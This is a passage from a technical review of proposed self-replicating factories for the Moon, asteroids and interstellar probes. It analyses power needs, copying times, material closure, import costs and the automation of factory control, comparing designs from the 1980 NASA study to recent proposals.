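Ellery assumes that a fully grown factory module of 20 tonnes needs 2 megawatts of electricity, which is 100 watts per kilogram, or about 3,160 MJ per kilogram over a year. If making 1 kg of finished machinery takes 500 MJ, the minimum copying time is 500 ÷ 3,160 of a year, or about 58 days. The assumed 500 MJ is not far above Guerrero González's 290 MJ for simple alloy parts and the 430 MJ for silicon calculated from the Florida test. At 290 MJ the minimum would be 34 days, and at 1,000 MJ, which may be more realistic for machinery with many electronic parts, it would be 116 days.

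The calculation leaves out the power supply. Ellery equates 2 megawatts with a solar array measuring 100 m by 100 m that converts 15 per cent of the sunlight into electricity. Schreiner and colleagues allow 20 kg of array for each kilowatt, so this one would weigh 40 tonnes, twice as much as the module. A complete copy needs its own array, and if that also takes 500 MJ per kilogram to make, the factory must produce 60 tonnes with the same 2 megawatts, and the minimum time rises to 174 days.

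The time is longer still because solar panels produce no power at night. Schreiner and colleagues assume that solar panels deliver power for at least 70 per cent of the year on the rim of Shackleton crater, near the south pole, and for half the year elsewhere on the Moon.

| Sunlight | Share of time with power | Minimum for a 20-tonne module alone | Minimum for the module and its 40-tonne array |
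|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 100% | 58 days | 174 days |
| Rim of Shackleton crater | 70% | 83 days | 248 days |
| Elsewhere on the Moon | 50% | 116 days | 347 days |

The last row assumes full power from dawn to dusk, which requires panels that turn to follow the Sun. Panels lying flat at the equator would average about 32 per cent of their noon output and raise the minimum for the module and array to about a year and a half.

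To work through a lunar night, which lasts about 354 hours, a 2-megawatt factory would need to store about 700 megawatt-hours. Batteries that hold 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh about 3,500 tonnes, 175 times as much as the module. It would be more sensible for a solar-powered factory away from the poles to shut down at night. Its reactors would then freeze solid every month, and it would spend part of each morning melting them again.

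Ellery prefers nuclear reactors for this reason. They would run day and night, but the factory would also have to copy the reactors, making their fuel, cladding and control rods from lunar and asteroid materials.

A free-flying solar array in the asteroid belt would avoid the long lunar night but receive much weaker sunlight. At 2.8 times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would need almost eight times the area to deliver 2 megawatts. At the same mass per square metre, it would weigh over 310 tonnes, and copying it along with the module would take at least about two and a half years.

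## Designs for a complete self-replicating factory

A complete design has to combine mining, refining, part-making, assembly and power in one set of machines that can make every machine in the set. It also has to specify the set's weight, its power use and the time it needs to copy itself. NASA's 1980 summer study, which lasted less than ten weeks, produced two such designs, and later proposals have mostly tried to make them smaller or simpler.

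### A factory that builds another factory

Freitas and Gilbreath set out both designs. The team planned factories that would run without people, because this was technically harder than remote control and another part of the study already covered remote control.

The first design, by the NASA engineers Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, follows the unit replication model, in which one factory builds a complete second factory. A processing plant digs up soil and refines it into sheets, bars, ingots and castings. A parts plant shapes these into parts and sends them to two depots. One depot supplies a production line for useful goods, and the other supplies a "universal constructor". A fixed station in the constructor sorts and loads the parts, and mobile machines carry them to a new site and build the second factory. The first factory's computer runs the second factory until it is complete,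 then copies its instructions to it and hands over control.

Each factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods. If it builds all three at once, they take three times as long as a single copy, and there are 40 factories after nine copying times. If it builds them one after another, the first copy can start on its own copies early, and there are 326 factories after the same time.

This factory's design assumes a solar plant that covers tens of square kilometres of the Moon and delivers tens of gigawatts, as much as ten or more large nuclear power stations.

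### A factory that grows from a seed

The second design follows the factory model and starts much smaller. A 100-tonne seed factory lands, unpacks itself into a disc 120 m across, and grows by adding machines at the edge.

1. Five paving robots melt levelled soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs of basalt, which form the factory floor. Radio beacons tell the robots where they are.
2. Mining robots, much like front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory. They carry the soil to hoppers and refill the inner edge of the pit with waste, so that the floor can later extend over it.
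3. The chemical sector sorts the soil into minerals with an electric field, then extracts the elements, mainly by dissolving the minerals in hydrofluoric acid.
4. The fabrication sector casts parts from basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium and finishes the most accurate ones with lasers. A separate line makes electronics.
5. The assembly sector stores the parts, fits them together and inspects the result. Mobile robots then install the new machines at the edge of the disc or use them for repairs.

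A computer at the centre directs the work, and a canopy of solar cells 3–4 m above the ground covers the whole floor.

The team estimated the mass of the canopy at 22 tonnes, the paving robots at 12 and the mining robots at 4.4. Its estimates for the chemical sector ranged from 15 to 76 tonnes, and those for the fabrication sector from 0.14 to 20. The fabrication range spans a factor of about 150, and this sector has to make every part, including the chips and the lasers. The whole seed would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes. It would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, nearly all of it for chemical processing, and the team used 1.7 megawatts as its working figure.

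The factory's memory holds 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A map of the landing site takes up more than a third, and the fabrication sector another third. That was a lot of memory in 1980, but it now fits on a cheap memory card. However, nobody has written the programs.

### What the closure figures measure

The study's numerical results on closure concern chemical elements, measured by mass. For each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio, which is the number of kilograms of soil needed to supply that element for 1 kg of machinery:

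Extraction ratio = share of the machinery ÷ (share of the soil × fraction recovered)

The calculation uses soil from the lunar maria that contains 6.8 per cent aluminium and 104 parts per million of carbon. The team assumed that refining would recover 93 per cent of every element. If a machine is 10 per cent aluminium, its ratio for aluminium is 0.10 ÷ (0.068 × 0.93), or about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If it is also 1 per cent carbon, its ratio for carbon is about 103. The same soil can yield both elements, so the higher ratio determines how much the factory has to dig.

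| Assumed composition of the machinery | Elements | Soil per kg of machinery | Soil for a 100-tonne copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's estimate for the growing factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tonnes |
| Average non-fuel materials used in the United States, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tonnes |
| Materials used by US industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tonnes |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kg of soil supplies more than 90 per cent of the mass. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent, so several designs rely on imports from Earth for that part.

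A factory that reached 100 per cent by this measure would have enough of every element but might still be unable to make a motor or a chip from them. The assumed recovery is also optimistic, because the reactor tested in Florida released only about a twentieth of the oxygen in its soil.

The study gives no figure for parts, only an argument. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro reasoned that all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, that a finite number of operations can make them, and that a finite set of machines can therefore make every machine. This is true, but the set might be as large as the world's industry. The team also stated that a design stays finite only if making each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of half a new kind, which in turn requires more, the total converges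 on 2,000. At 0.9 of a new kind, the total converges on 10,000, and at 1.0 it never stops growing. The team did not know the true average and stated that the minimum size of a self-sufficient set of machines was unknown.

### The one-year copying time

The team chose the seed's mass and copying time before estimating its parts. The mass, 100 tonnes, was roughly the payload of four Apollo landings. It was also within the range of earlier estimates, which ran from 15–107 tonnes for partly self-replicating lunar factories to 433 tonnes for an interstellar probe, and NASA's former administrator Robert Frosch had mentioned the figure in public. The copying time of one year had even less justification. Freitas and Zachary (1981) call it a "trial replication time" in their conference paper on the growing factory.

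The team's mass estimates allow a partial check of the assumed replication time of one year. They are for machinery that makes 100 tonnes a year, which would take 0.63 years to make its own mass if it weighs 63 tonnes and 1.46 years if it weighs 146 tonnes. The assumption is consistent with this range, but the team emphasised that its estimates are crude.

These are also "working years". In the study's growth table, each one equals two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops at night. Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but this would take 20 calendar years according to their table.

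That figure also depends on all the factories working together on each new one, which makes growth faster. If one factory takes a year to build a copy, two take half a year and 12,000 take about 44 minutes. This requires every new machine to be useful as soon as it is finished, without waiting for parts or for the rest of its factory. With ordinary doubling, output after the same 20 calendar years would be 51,200 tonnes a year, about a twenty-fourth as much.

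The energy budget has little margin. Over a working year, 1.7 megawatts provides about 540 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of a 100-tonne copy, only slightly more than the 500 MJ assumed in the earlier calculation for Ellery's module.

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the study's other figures. It allows 20 calendar years of copying after the seed is set up.

| Assumption | Calendar years to double | Factories after 20 years |
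|---|---|---|
| One working year per copy, as in the study | 2 | 1,024 |
| The machinery weighs 146 tonnes, the top of the estimated range | 2.9 | About 117 |
| Each copy needs a working year of setting up, as the seed does | 2.9 | 89 running, 55 being set up |
| Making 1 kg of machinery takes 1,000 MJ | 3.7 | About 41 |
| Production needs 11.5 megawatts but has only 1.7 | 13.5 | About 3 |

The third row applies to copies at new sites. A factory that expands in place can use each machine as soon as it is installed, but it still has to pave the ground first, and paving the original floor takes the five robots a whole working year. None of the rows allows for breakdowns or missing parts. Even without these, the result ranges from about 3 factories to 1,024 under assumptions that the study allows or that later measurements make plausible. The growth table assumes a one-year copying time and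 is not evidence that a factory could achieve it.

### Four stages of demonstration

The team proposed building up to the factory in four phases, each with less help than the one before.

- **Phase A.** A robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its own program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate then has to do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test.
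- **Phase B.** The robot receives additional parts and also assembles useful objects.
- **Phase C.** The robot receives only industrial stock, such as metal bars and sheets. It has to make all its parts, along with the machines that make the parts.
- **Phase D.** The system receives only natural soil, ores and minerals, and makes its own stock.

None of the robots described earlier has completed Phase A. The Lego robot and the Cornell cubes did not copy their own programs, and the robots in *Robotic Budding* needed an operator. None of the three teams reported a copy that went on to make its own copy. The frog cells have passed something like the Fertility Test, but they have no program to copy and build only more clusters.

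Work on the later phases has proceeded in separate projects. The MIT lattice robots cover part of Phase B, RepRap printers and the home-made motor by Moses and colleagues cover parts of Phase C, and the laboratory tests on simulated soil cover part of Phase D. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), which presents a concept for small replicating spacecraft, counts self-assembling systems as the only self-replicating hardware so far.

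In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team urged NASA to start on a laboratory demonstration at once and to have a factory working on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. Phase A still seems the right place to start, and a modern robot arm with cameras might well complete it using prepared parts. This would be modest compared with a lunar factory, but it would at least demonstrate a second generation.

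### Desert machines and a smaller lunar seed

In *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems* (1995), the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt imagined a colony on Earth, in a desert, where robots 10–30 cm long would run on electrified ceramic tracks between fixed machines and fields of solar cells. The tracks would supply power and simplify navigation, much as the powered floor did for the Cornell cubes, but the colony would have to make its own tracks. It would extract the ten or so most common elements from the soil by heating it with carbon.

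A desert is an easier place for a self-replicating factory than the Moon, because the air contains carbon dioxide and some water, the nights are short, and people can drive out with spare parts. But Lackner and Wendt did not work out everything their desert colony would need, so their proposal leaves the question of closure open.

Gregory Chirikjian, whose group at Johns Hopkins built the Lego robot, designed a self-replicating lunar factory in a six-month study for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts in 2003–2004, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. The finished factory would cover about a square kilometre and have five subsystems: multipurpose robots, a refinery, a parts plant, a solar power system, and electromagnetic guns to launch products into orbit or new factories to other parts of the Moon. The first delivery would weigh only 5–10 tonnes and consist of two robots, a small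 furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels.

This seed has a tenth or less of the mass of NASA's, but it does much less by itself. Operators on Earth control the robots that build the full factory, so part of the saving in mass comes from moving control to Earth. The study's stated aim was a factory with no inputs beyond what the Moon provides, but its conclusion refers to "little input" from elsewhere, which is a weaker requirement.

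Chirikjian also replaced microchips with relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but easier to make from lunar materials. Besides self-copying robots like the Lego one, his group tested other pieces of the design with ordinary materials:

- The group showed that an actuator, a device that produces movement, could be put together from cast shapes and molten metal, using stand-in materials.
- A conveyor fed lines of code to a control circuit made of transistors in Lego blocks. The circuit turned each line into one of seven movements of a robot, which collected parts from three feeders to build another circuit and another copy of the code.

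The last experiment comes closer to von Neumann's scheme than the Lego robot does, because the system copies its instructions as well as its hardware. The system still depends on the feeders, the conveyor and a supply of transistors. The study concluded that the complete factory appeared feasible with technology expected within 10 to 40 years, by 2044 at the latest. Its experiments are better evidence for the separate steps than for that timetable, because nobody had combined the steps.

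### Ellery's lunar system

Ellery starts with the materials the Moon can supply and then chooses machines that need nothing else. He uses the same few components throughout, which shortens the list of things the factory has to make. Motors drive the printers, pumps, drills and rovers, and vacuum tubes are used both in the electronics and to generate power. In his 2016 version, mirrors or lenses focus sunlight on a surface that gives off electrons when heated, and flywheels store energy for the night. Ellery expects about 10 per cent of the heat to become electricity.

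Even this short list includes elements scarce in lunar soil. The tubes need nickel and tungsten, the cutting tools need tungsten, and the light sensors need selenium. Lunar highland rock contains about 0.3 grams of tungsten per tonne, so a 1 kg cutting tool with 9 per cent tungsten would use all the tungsten in 300 tonnes of rock. Ellery would therefore mine the remains of metallic asteroids that struck the Moon long ago. Local variations in gravity and magnetism suggest where to look, for example around the rim of the South Pole–Aitken basin, a huge crater on the far side. He admits that these deposits may lie too deep for surface digging, in which case the factory would have to drill. The rest of his design only scoops up loose soil.

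The 2016 version also deliberately imports salt from Earth to supply the chlorine needed to make silicone plastics. The factory recycles its chlorine, but each new factory needs its own stock, so anyone who controls the salt can stop the copying. Ellery sees this as a safeguard against uncontrolled replication, but it also means the system is not fully autonomous.

The salt affects his cost estimate too. His example is a 1-tonne seed delivered at $2 million per kilogram, or $2 billion in total. After 1,000 copies, the delivery cost falls to $2,000 per kilogram of factory. But if each copy needed 10 kg of imported salt, delivering it would add $20 million per factory, or $20,000 per kilogram of factory, ten times his figure.

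By 2025 the design used aluminium, which the earlier version avoided, and nuclear reactors instead of focused sunlight for electricity. Ellery argues that adding asteroid material "permits full physical closure", and suggests that machines could steer asteroids to the Moon and land them softly. Ellery bases the closure claim on a network of chemical reactions in which one process uses another's products. The network is a good argument that the elements are obtainable, but it doesn't show that the plants would run at matching rates, recover enough of their reagents or fit into a 20-tonne module.

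### Probes and asteroids

Freitas had designed a factory for deep space before the NASA study. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), a spacecraft carries a 433-tonne seed to another star, where the seed grows over about 500 years into an industry that can build more probes. Freitas based the seed's composition on the materials consumed by American industry, the 84-element case in the table of extraction ratios. Such a seed would have to process about 1.3 million tonnes of lunar mare soil to copy itself. The probe could not rely on imported parts or timely advice from home, so it would need complete closure from the start. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) points out that probes like this require considerable computing power and a whole manufacturing infrastructure, of which the spacecraft is only one product.

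Asteroids closer to Earth are easier to reach but awkward to build on. On a body a few hundred metres across, gravity is about a hundred-thousandth of Earth's, so a 100-tonne seed would press on the ground only as hard as a 1 kg object does on Earth. A digger that pushed down with more force than that would lift itself off the surface unless it was anchored. Anything that left the surface at more than about 0.2 metres per second would never fall back. NASA's lunar design uses gravity to keep loaders on the ground, fill hoppers, pour metal into moulds and hold waste in a pit. An asteroid factory would need clamps, closed containers or spinning machinery to do these jobs, and it would have to copy this extra equipment too.

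A small asteroid's mass also limits growth. A sphere 350 m across with twice the density of water contains about 45 million tonnes. At 45 kg of raw material per kilogram of machinery, that is enough for about 10,000 seeds of 100 tonnes, or 13 doublings. At 2,984 kg, it is enough for 150 seeds, or 7 doublings. The real ratios would depend on the asteroid. Ellery's objection that the elements a factory needs are spread over bodies in different orbits still applies.

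*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes landing a seed with a target mass of 8 tonnes on an asteroid and turning the asteroid into the framework of a space habitat. Robots called spiders would do the work without supplies or direction from Earth. The proposal aims for "full closure", by which it means finishing the habitat with no further deliveries. The spiders can make a growing number of simple tools from the asteroid, but much of the more sophisticated equipment is beyond them. The seed carries supplies for only a limited number of spiders, so their number soon stops growing and the seed never makes a complete copy of itself.

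*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a factory that explicitly relies on outside help. Astronauts run the factory in the asteroid belt, operators on Earth run its lunar version, and most of the complicated machinery comes from Earth. The proposal counts the factory as doubled when its mass, energy supply and production of machines have all doubled. It also notes that the team of astronauts has to grow with the factory, a need for more people that designs with remote control often don't account for.

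### The designs compared

The table covers the main designs for the Moon and beyond.

| Design | Seed mass | Power | Closure | Copying time | Human role | Built so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar probe, 1980 | 433 tonnes | No figure in the NASA study | Complete, as a requirement; 84 elements | About 500 years to grow an industry that builds probes | None | Nothing |
| NASA growing factory, 1980 | 100 tonnes chosen; 63–146 estimated | 1.7 megawatts; range 0.47–11.5 estimated | Elements: 100% by mass, calculated from assumed recovery; parts: no figure | One working year, or two calendar years, assumed | None; remote control as an option | Nothing |
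| Johns Hopkins lunar factory, 2003–2004 | 5–10 tonnes | Solar; total not reported | Nearly complete, as an aim | Not reported | Operators on Earth direct the building | Robots from ready-made subsystems; a circuit that copies itself; trial parts |
| Carleton lunar system, 2016–2025 | 1 tonne in a costing example; 20 tonnes for a grown module, assumed | 2 megawatts per module, assumed | Complete with asteroid material, argued from chemistry; salt imported in 2016 | Not reported | Supervision from Earth, kept to a minimum | Motors and a simple control circuit |
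| Asteroid restructuring, 2023 | 8 tonnes, as a target | Sunlight through lenses for heat | Complete for the habitat, as an aim; not for the robots | No complete copy intended | None | Nothing |

The seeds have become lighter since 1980, partly because the equipment has improved. Metzger and colleagues allow 0.35 tonnes for excavators, based on field-tested machines, while NASA's seed had 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. But most of the lighter seeds also do less, because they start with an incomplete set of machines, rely on operators, or never copy their most complicated parts.

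Power per kilogram of factory has risen from 17 watts in NASA's seed to 100 watts in Ellery's module. At 500 MJ per kilogram, NASA's seed could make its own mass in about 340 days of continuous power, compared with the 58 days calculated earlier for Ellery's module. Most of this apparent gain in speed comes from the larger power supply Ellery assumes, which his 20 tonnes may not include.

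## Starting with a partial factory and imported parts

A small seed factory can grow into a large one without making everything it needs, as long as Earth keeps sending what it cannot make. The factory makes heavy, simple products first and raises its closure, the share of its own needs it can produce, over time. This makes the first delivery cheaper, but later deliveries can become very large.

The easiest things to make locally are bulk products such as soil shielding, rather than machines. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that shielding one hectare of a Martian settlement from cosmic rays takes about 63,000 tonnes of local material, equal to 630 deliveries of 100 tonnes. Moving soil requires diggers but no refinery. Counting that soil can make closure by mass misleading. A site with 630 tonnes of imported machinery under it would be 99 per cent local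 by mass, even if it had made no machines. The calculations below therefore count only machinery.

### The arithmetic of imported parts

If the factory's closure by mass is c, imports weigh (1 − c) times the mass added. After ten doublings, a 100-tonne seed grows to 102,400 tonnes, an increase of 102,300. At 96 per cent closure, this growth takes 4,092 tonnes of imports, about 41 times the mass of the seed. At 99.9 per cent, it takes about 102 tonnes.

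Half of these imports go into the last doubling, so a factory can grow for years before imports limit it. Suppose Earth can send at most I tonnes a year. Once the factory needs more than that, it stops growing exponentially and adds a constant I/(1 − c) tonnes a year.

The table assumes a 100-tonne seed that could double every year, a limit of 100 tonnes of imports a year, and no stockpiling.

| Closure by mass | Imports for ten doublings, without a limit | Growth per year once imports reach the limit | Mass after ten years, with the limit |
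|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 7,600 tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes | 15,700 tonnes |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | 42,800 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes (not yet reached) | 102,400 tonnes |

Raising closure from 96 to 99.9 per cent cuts the imported share by a factor of 40, but this allows only about five more doublings before the limit applies. Imports would stay at the 4 tonnes of the first doubling only if the imported share halved every time the factory doubled. By the tenth doubling, each tonne of new machinery could contain only 78 grams of imported parts.

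Wear limits growth further. If 5 per cent of the machinery wears out each year and the replacements also have 96 per cent closure, the factory stops growing at 50,000 tonnes, because replacements then use all 100 tonnes of imports.

### Six generations of lunar machines

Metzger and colleagues propose raising closure in stages, using a spreadsheet model they first published in 2013. They avoid the term "self-replicator" because each generation of machines builds something different from itself.

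The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid assembly robots called robonauts, and a 2-tonne power station. It makes 4 kg of parts an hour, but its alloys are so poor that the second generation has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Metzger and colleagues compare these crude machines to those of the 1700s, and expect later generations to catch up with modern industry within a few decades.

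| Generation | What it makes | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Earth sends complete machines | Remote control, or people at a lunar outpost |
| 2 | The same in larger amounts; extra machines then add plastics and rubbers | Earth sends boxes of electronics; the extra machines make crude components | Remote control |
| 3 | More chemicals and simple fabrics | 90% local; Earth sends the chips | Remote control, with trials of autonomy |
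| 4 | Layered materials and large machines, including those that print chips | 95% local | Closely supervised autonomy |
| 5 | Chips, and robots for the asteroid belt | 99% local | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6 | All the materials and machines it needs | 100% local | Nearly full autonomy |

The percentages are targets, and the model does not show how a factory would reach them. Metzger and colleagues aim for complete closure because even light parts would have a large total mass as the industry grows. Electronics make up about 390 kg of the first set, or 5 per cent. In the base case the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes. If 5 per cent of that were electronics from Earth, the imports would weigh 2,000 tonnes.

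With local electronics, the base case needs 41 tonnes from Earth, including the first set of machines. Each generation lasts two years, and the industry ends up with as many as 100,000 robonauts. In a slower case, the machines pause often enough to halve their average output. Total deliveries then fall to 12 tonnes, but the industry ends with only 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robonauts. Its mass stays near 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics, and then grows rapidly. This is a sensible way to save on imports, because the factory grows most when each new tonne needs little or nothing from Earth.

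### Operators and the progress of robots

People on Earth control the first robonauts. The signal delay is too long for an operator to assemble parts by live video, so the operator works in a virtual copy of the scene and the robonaut imitates the movements as closely as it can. Software then updates the virtual scene to match the real one.

Metzger and colleagues expect this to need "a growing and expensive workforce", and they leave its cost out of the model. Without autonomy, the industry would employ nearly 300,000 operators on 40-hour weeks if each of 100,000 robonauts needed one operator at a time and worked whenever the factory had power (70 per cent of the time).

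The model avoids this by assuming steady progress in robotics. It uses a scale by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared robots to animals:

- **Lizard level, by 2020:** a robot recognises objects well enough to guide its movements.
- **Mouse level, by 2030:** it improves through simple positive and negative feedback.
- **Monkey level, by 2040:** it keeps a mental model of the world, including what others intend.
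- **Human level, by 2050:** it reasons abstractly and can deal with the unexpected.

Metzger and colleagues write that the lunar industry needs only mouse-level robots by the end, but their table lists monkey-like intelligence for the sixth generation. By Moravec's dates, monkey-level robots arrive ten years after mouse-level ones.

### Changing one assumption

The launched mass depends heavily on how fast robonauts work. In the base case, one robonaut takes four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the sixth. If assembly takes three times as long, the launched mass rises from 41 to about 83 tonnes, because the factory needs more robonauts in the early years, when they still come from Earth. If assembly takes a third as long, the mass falls to about 12 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues find that even with slower assembly, adding six to eight years to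 the schedule would keep the launched mass at or below 41 tonnes.

Less sunlight has a larger effect on growth. Cutting the working time from 70 to 40 per cent leaves the final industry at less than a tenth of the size, because each generation produces four-sevenths as much and over five rounds of building this compounds to (4/7)⁵, or about 6 per cent.

The printers in the model work at 0.5 kg an hour, while the commercial machines of the time managed 0.10–0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which they expect to reach 1 kg an hour.

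The refinery looks harder to fix. Metzger and colleagues assume it turns 20 kg of soil an hour into 3.15 kg of metal using 10 kilowatts of electricity, which is about 6 kg of soil and 11 MJ per kilogram of metal. The plant that Guerrero González modelled in 2020 needs about 120 kg of soil and 290 MJ for each kilogram of alloy. At that rate, 10 kilowatts would produce about 0.12 kg an hour, a twenty-fifth of the assumed output. The comparison is a little unfair, because the refinery also uses heat from concentrated sunlight and the 290 MJ includes the energy for making oxygen. But sunlight would have to supply most of the refinery's energy to close the gap.

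The launch cost is also uncertain. Metzger and colleagues put it at about $0.5 billion for 12 tonnes, but this covers only the trip to low Earth orbit. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 480*, a newsletter on AI research, roughly estimated the cost using SpaceX's Starship, including refuelling in orbit and landing on the Moon. At list prices, he got $1.5 billion for 12 tonnes and $4.2 billion for 41 tonnes, or between $100,000 and $125,000 per kilogram. Neither estimate includes developing the machines or paying the operators.

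The 4,092 tonnes of imports in the earlier example would cost about $400 billion at $100,000 per kilogram. Closure of 99.9 per cent would reduce that to about $10 billion.

### A factory guided by people

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a factory that relies on operators and imported machinery, and argues that a fully automatic one may need technology from the distant future. In the lunar version, tens of thousands of computers on Earth would monitor and control the metalworking and assembly.

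The two proposals differ on solar cells. Metzger's first set makes its own, but the guided factory would import them and make only the glass covers locally, because depositing layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick may be too difficult for a lunar base. Solar cells are well suited to importing because they are light and hard to make. Bare cells available in 1989 produced 1,700 watts per kilogram, so enough for 2 megawatts would weigh about 1.2 tonnes. The complete array in the earlier calculation for Ellery's module weighs 40 tonnes.

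Under the proposal, the staff increases by "a factor a little less than 2" each time the factory doubles, and the total payload from Earth may be greater during exponential growth than while people are setting up the factory. If the factor is 1.9, a staff of ten grows to about 6,100 after ten doublings, compared with 10,240 if it doubled every time. Output per person rises by only two-thirds while the factory grows a thousandfold.

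The seed factory would also be large. Under the proposal, ten to twelve doublings would result in several million tonnes of structures and machinery. If the total is 3 million tonnes, the seed must weigh between about 700 and 3,000 tonnes. Colonising the solar system this way would cost an estimated $500 billion or more.

### A probe that carries its own electronics

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, by Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein, applies partial closure to a spacecraft of about 70 kg. The probe would collect metal powder from one type of asteroid and organic material from another, mix them into a paste and print parts from it. Heating would then burn off the organic material and fuse the metal. The printer weighs 5 kg and uses 50 watts.

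The probe would make its own frames, brackets, antennas and other mechanical parts, but it would carry the computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring for every copy. Borgue and Hein estimate that it could make about 70 per cent of its mass on site (47 kg), with the other 23 kg brought from Earth.

That percentage is a poor measure of how useful the copying is. About 45 of the 47 kg is equipment for collecting material and printing parts, which an ordinary 25 kg probe would not need, so each copy saves only 2 kg of launch mass. The 70 per cent is also too high, because it includes all of the collecting and printing equipment as local mass, although Borgue and Hein list its circuits, cables and the electrical parts of its actuators among the parts to bring from Earth.

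Borgue and Hein calculate that launching the replicating probe becomes cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 replications. The number is very sensitive to the mass of the carried parts. If these weigh 23 kg per copy, n probes require 70 + 23(n − 1) kg at launch, compared with 25n kg for ordinary probes, and replication requires less launch mass from the 24th probe. If they weigh 21 kg, exactly 30 per cent of the probe's mass, it does so from the 13th. Borgue and Hein find that raising the share made locally to 75 per cent would reduce the number of replications to 7, and raising it to 90 per cent would reduce it to 4. They consider only launch costs, so including the cost of developing the probe would increase the number of replications needed to break even.

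The original also has to carry the parts for all its descendants. At 23 kg of parts per copy, 17 copies need 391 kg, more than five times the mass of the probe. Copies can speed up the process by sharing the stock and working at the same time, but copying stops when the parts run out.

### When partial closure is enough

Partial closure can quickly reduce the mass sent from Earth if the aim is to make goods. Turyshev models a plant that makes 100 tonnes of products a year. The plant and its power supply weigh about 123 tonnes, and it needs about 16 tonnes of supplies and replacements from Earth each year. If the plant takes three years to reach full output, deliveries over ten years total 419 tonnes, compared with 1,000 tonnes for shipping the products themselves. The inputs are assumed, not measured, but the plant would still save mass if it needed considerably more support. It doesn't have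 to copy itself, so its imports stay roughly constant.

Metzger was optimistic about going further. Fortune's *yes we can build industry in space and we should start now* (2016) quotes him as writing that the main challenge is "neither technology nor cost but simply convincing people it is realistic". His later economic study, *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), is more cautious about manufacturing and assumes that factories on Earth will make the machines for lunar industry, "at least at first".

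Even Ellery, who designs for complete closure, accepts some imports at the start. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a 2020 paper in which he allows for electronics, actuators and sensors from Earth, which the factory would install automatically.

The strongest objection to stopping at partial closure is that the last imports may be indispensable. Turyshev says a factory can be 99 per cent local by mass and still depend completely on the remaining 1 per cent, such as electronics, seals and catalysts. He would also count expert advice, software checks and calibration standards from Earth as outside support. A factory with a stock of long-lasting spares can run for years without being self-sustaining.

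Reliance on imports and human work matters more the further the factory has to grow. A plant that doubles three or four times and then makes propellant can manage with a few per cent of imports and a team of operators. A plant meant to keep doubling needs both the imported mass and the human work per tonne of machinery to fall about as fast as the factory grows. The number of RepRap printers doubled about ten times without meeting this condition, but only because ordinary factories could easily supply the extra motors and circuit boards.

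## Running and repairing a factory without people

Human work per tonne of machinery can keep falling only if machines take over control as well as labour. Control of a factory involves six jobs:

- **Planning:** deciding what to make, in which order and on which machine.
- **Perception:** finding out where parts, tools and products are.
- **Exceptions:** dealing with interruptions. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the example of a part that slips from the gripper. The robot should work out what happened and grasp the part again, rather than stop or blindly repeat the movement.
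- **Inspection:** checking parts, finished machines and the tools themselves.
- **Maintenance:** replacing what wears out and repairing what breaks.
- **Redesign:** finding another way when the factory cannot make a part, as Vik Olliver did when he replaced one of the RepRap printer's toothed belts with bath-plug chain.

The most automated factories can schedule work, locate parts and inspect products for long periods without people, and they can handle some routine exceptions. People still do most of the maintenance and redesign. The NASA team's 1980 *Conclusions and Recommendations* already listed machines repairing other machines among the available concepts, but practice has lagged well behind.

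### Factories that run unattended

The Japanese company FANUC, which makes robots and machine tools, is the usual example of robots building robots. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes machining cells that can run without people for long hours, including nights and weekends, while instruments monitor changes in accuracy. Robots also assemble and test the amplifiers that drive FANUC's motors. Workers still help assemble spindles and heavy units. The trade journal Industrial Automation India reports that several lines can run unattended for weeks and that robots assemble other robots, while people still handle system design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision. Neither account gives the number of stoppages.

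FANUC comes close to the factory model of replication, in which a set of machines makes the machines in the set. Its moulding machines produce plastic parts for its controllers and motors, and its robots load the machine tools that cut parts for new robots, machine tools and moulding machines. But people do the difficult jobs, and FANUC buys its chips and metal.

Engineers call a plant that needs no workers on the floor a "dark factory", because it could run with the lights off. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, considers them easiest to set up for mass production of one standard product on a fixed schedule. A replicating factory would be much harder to set up, since it would have to make every kind of machine it contains, many in small numbers.

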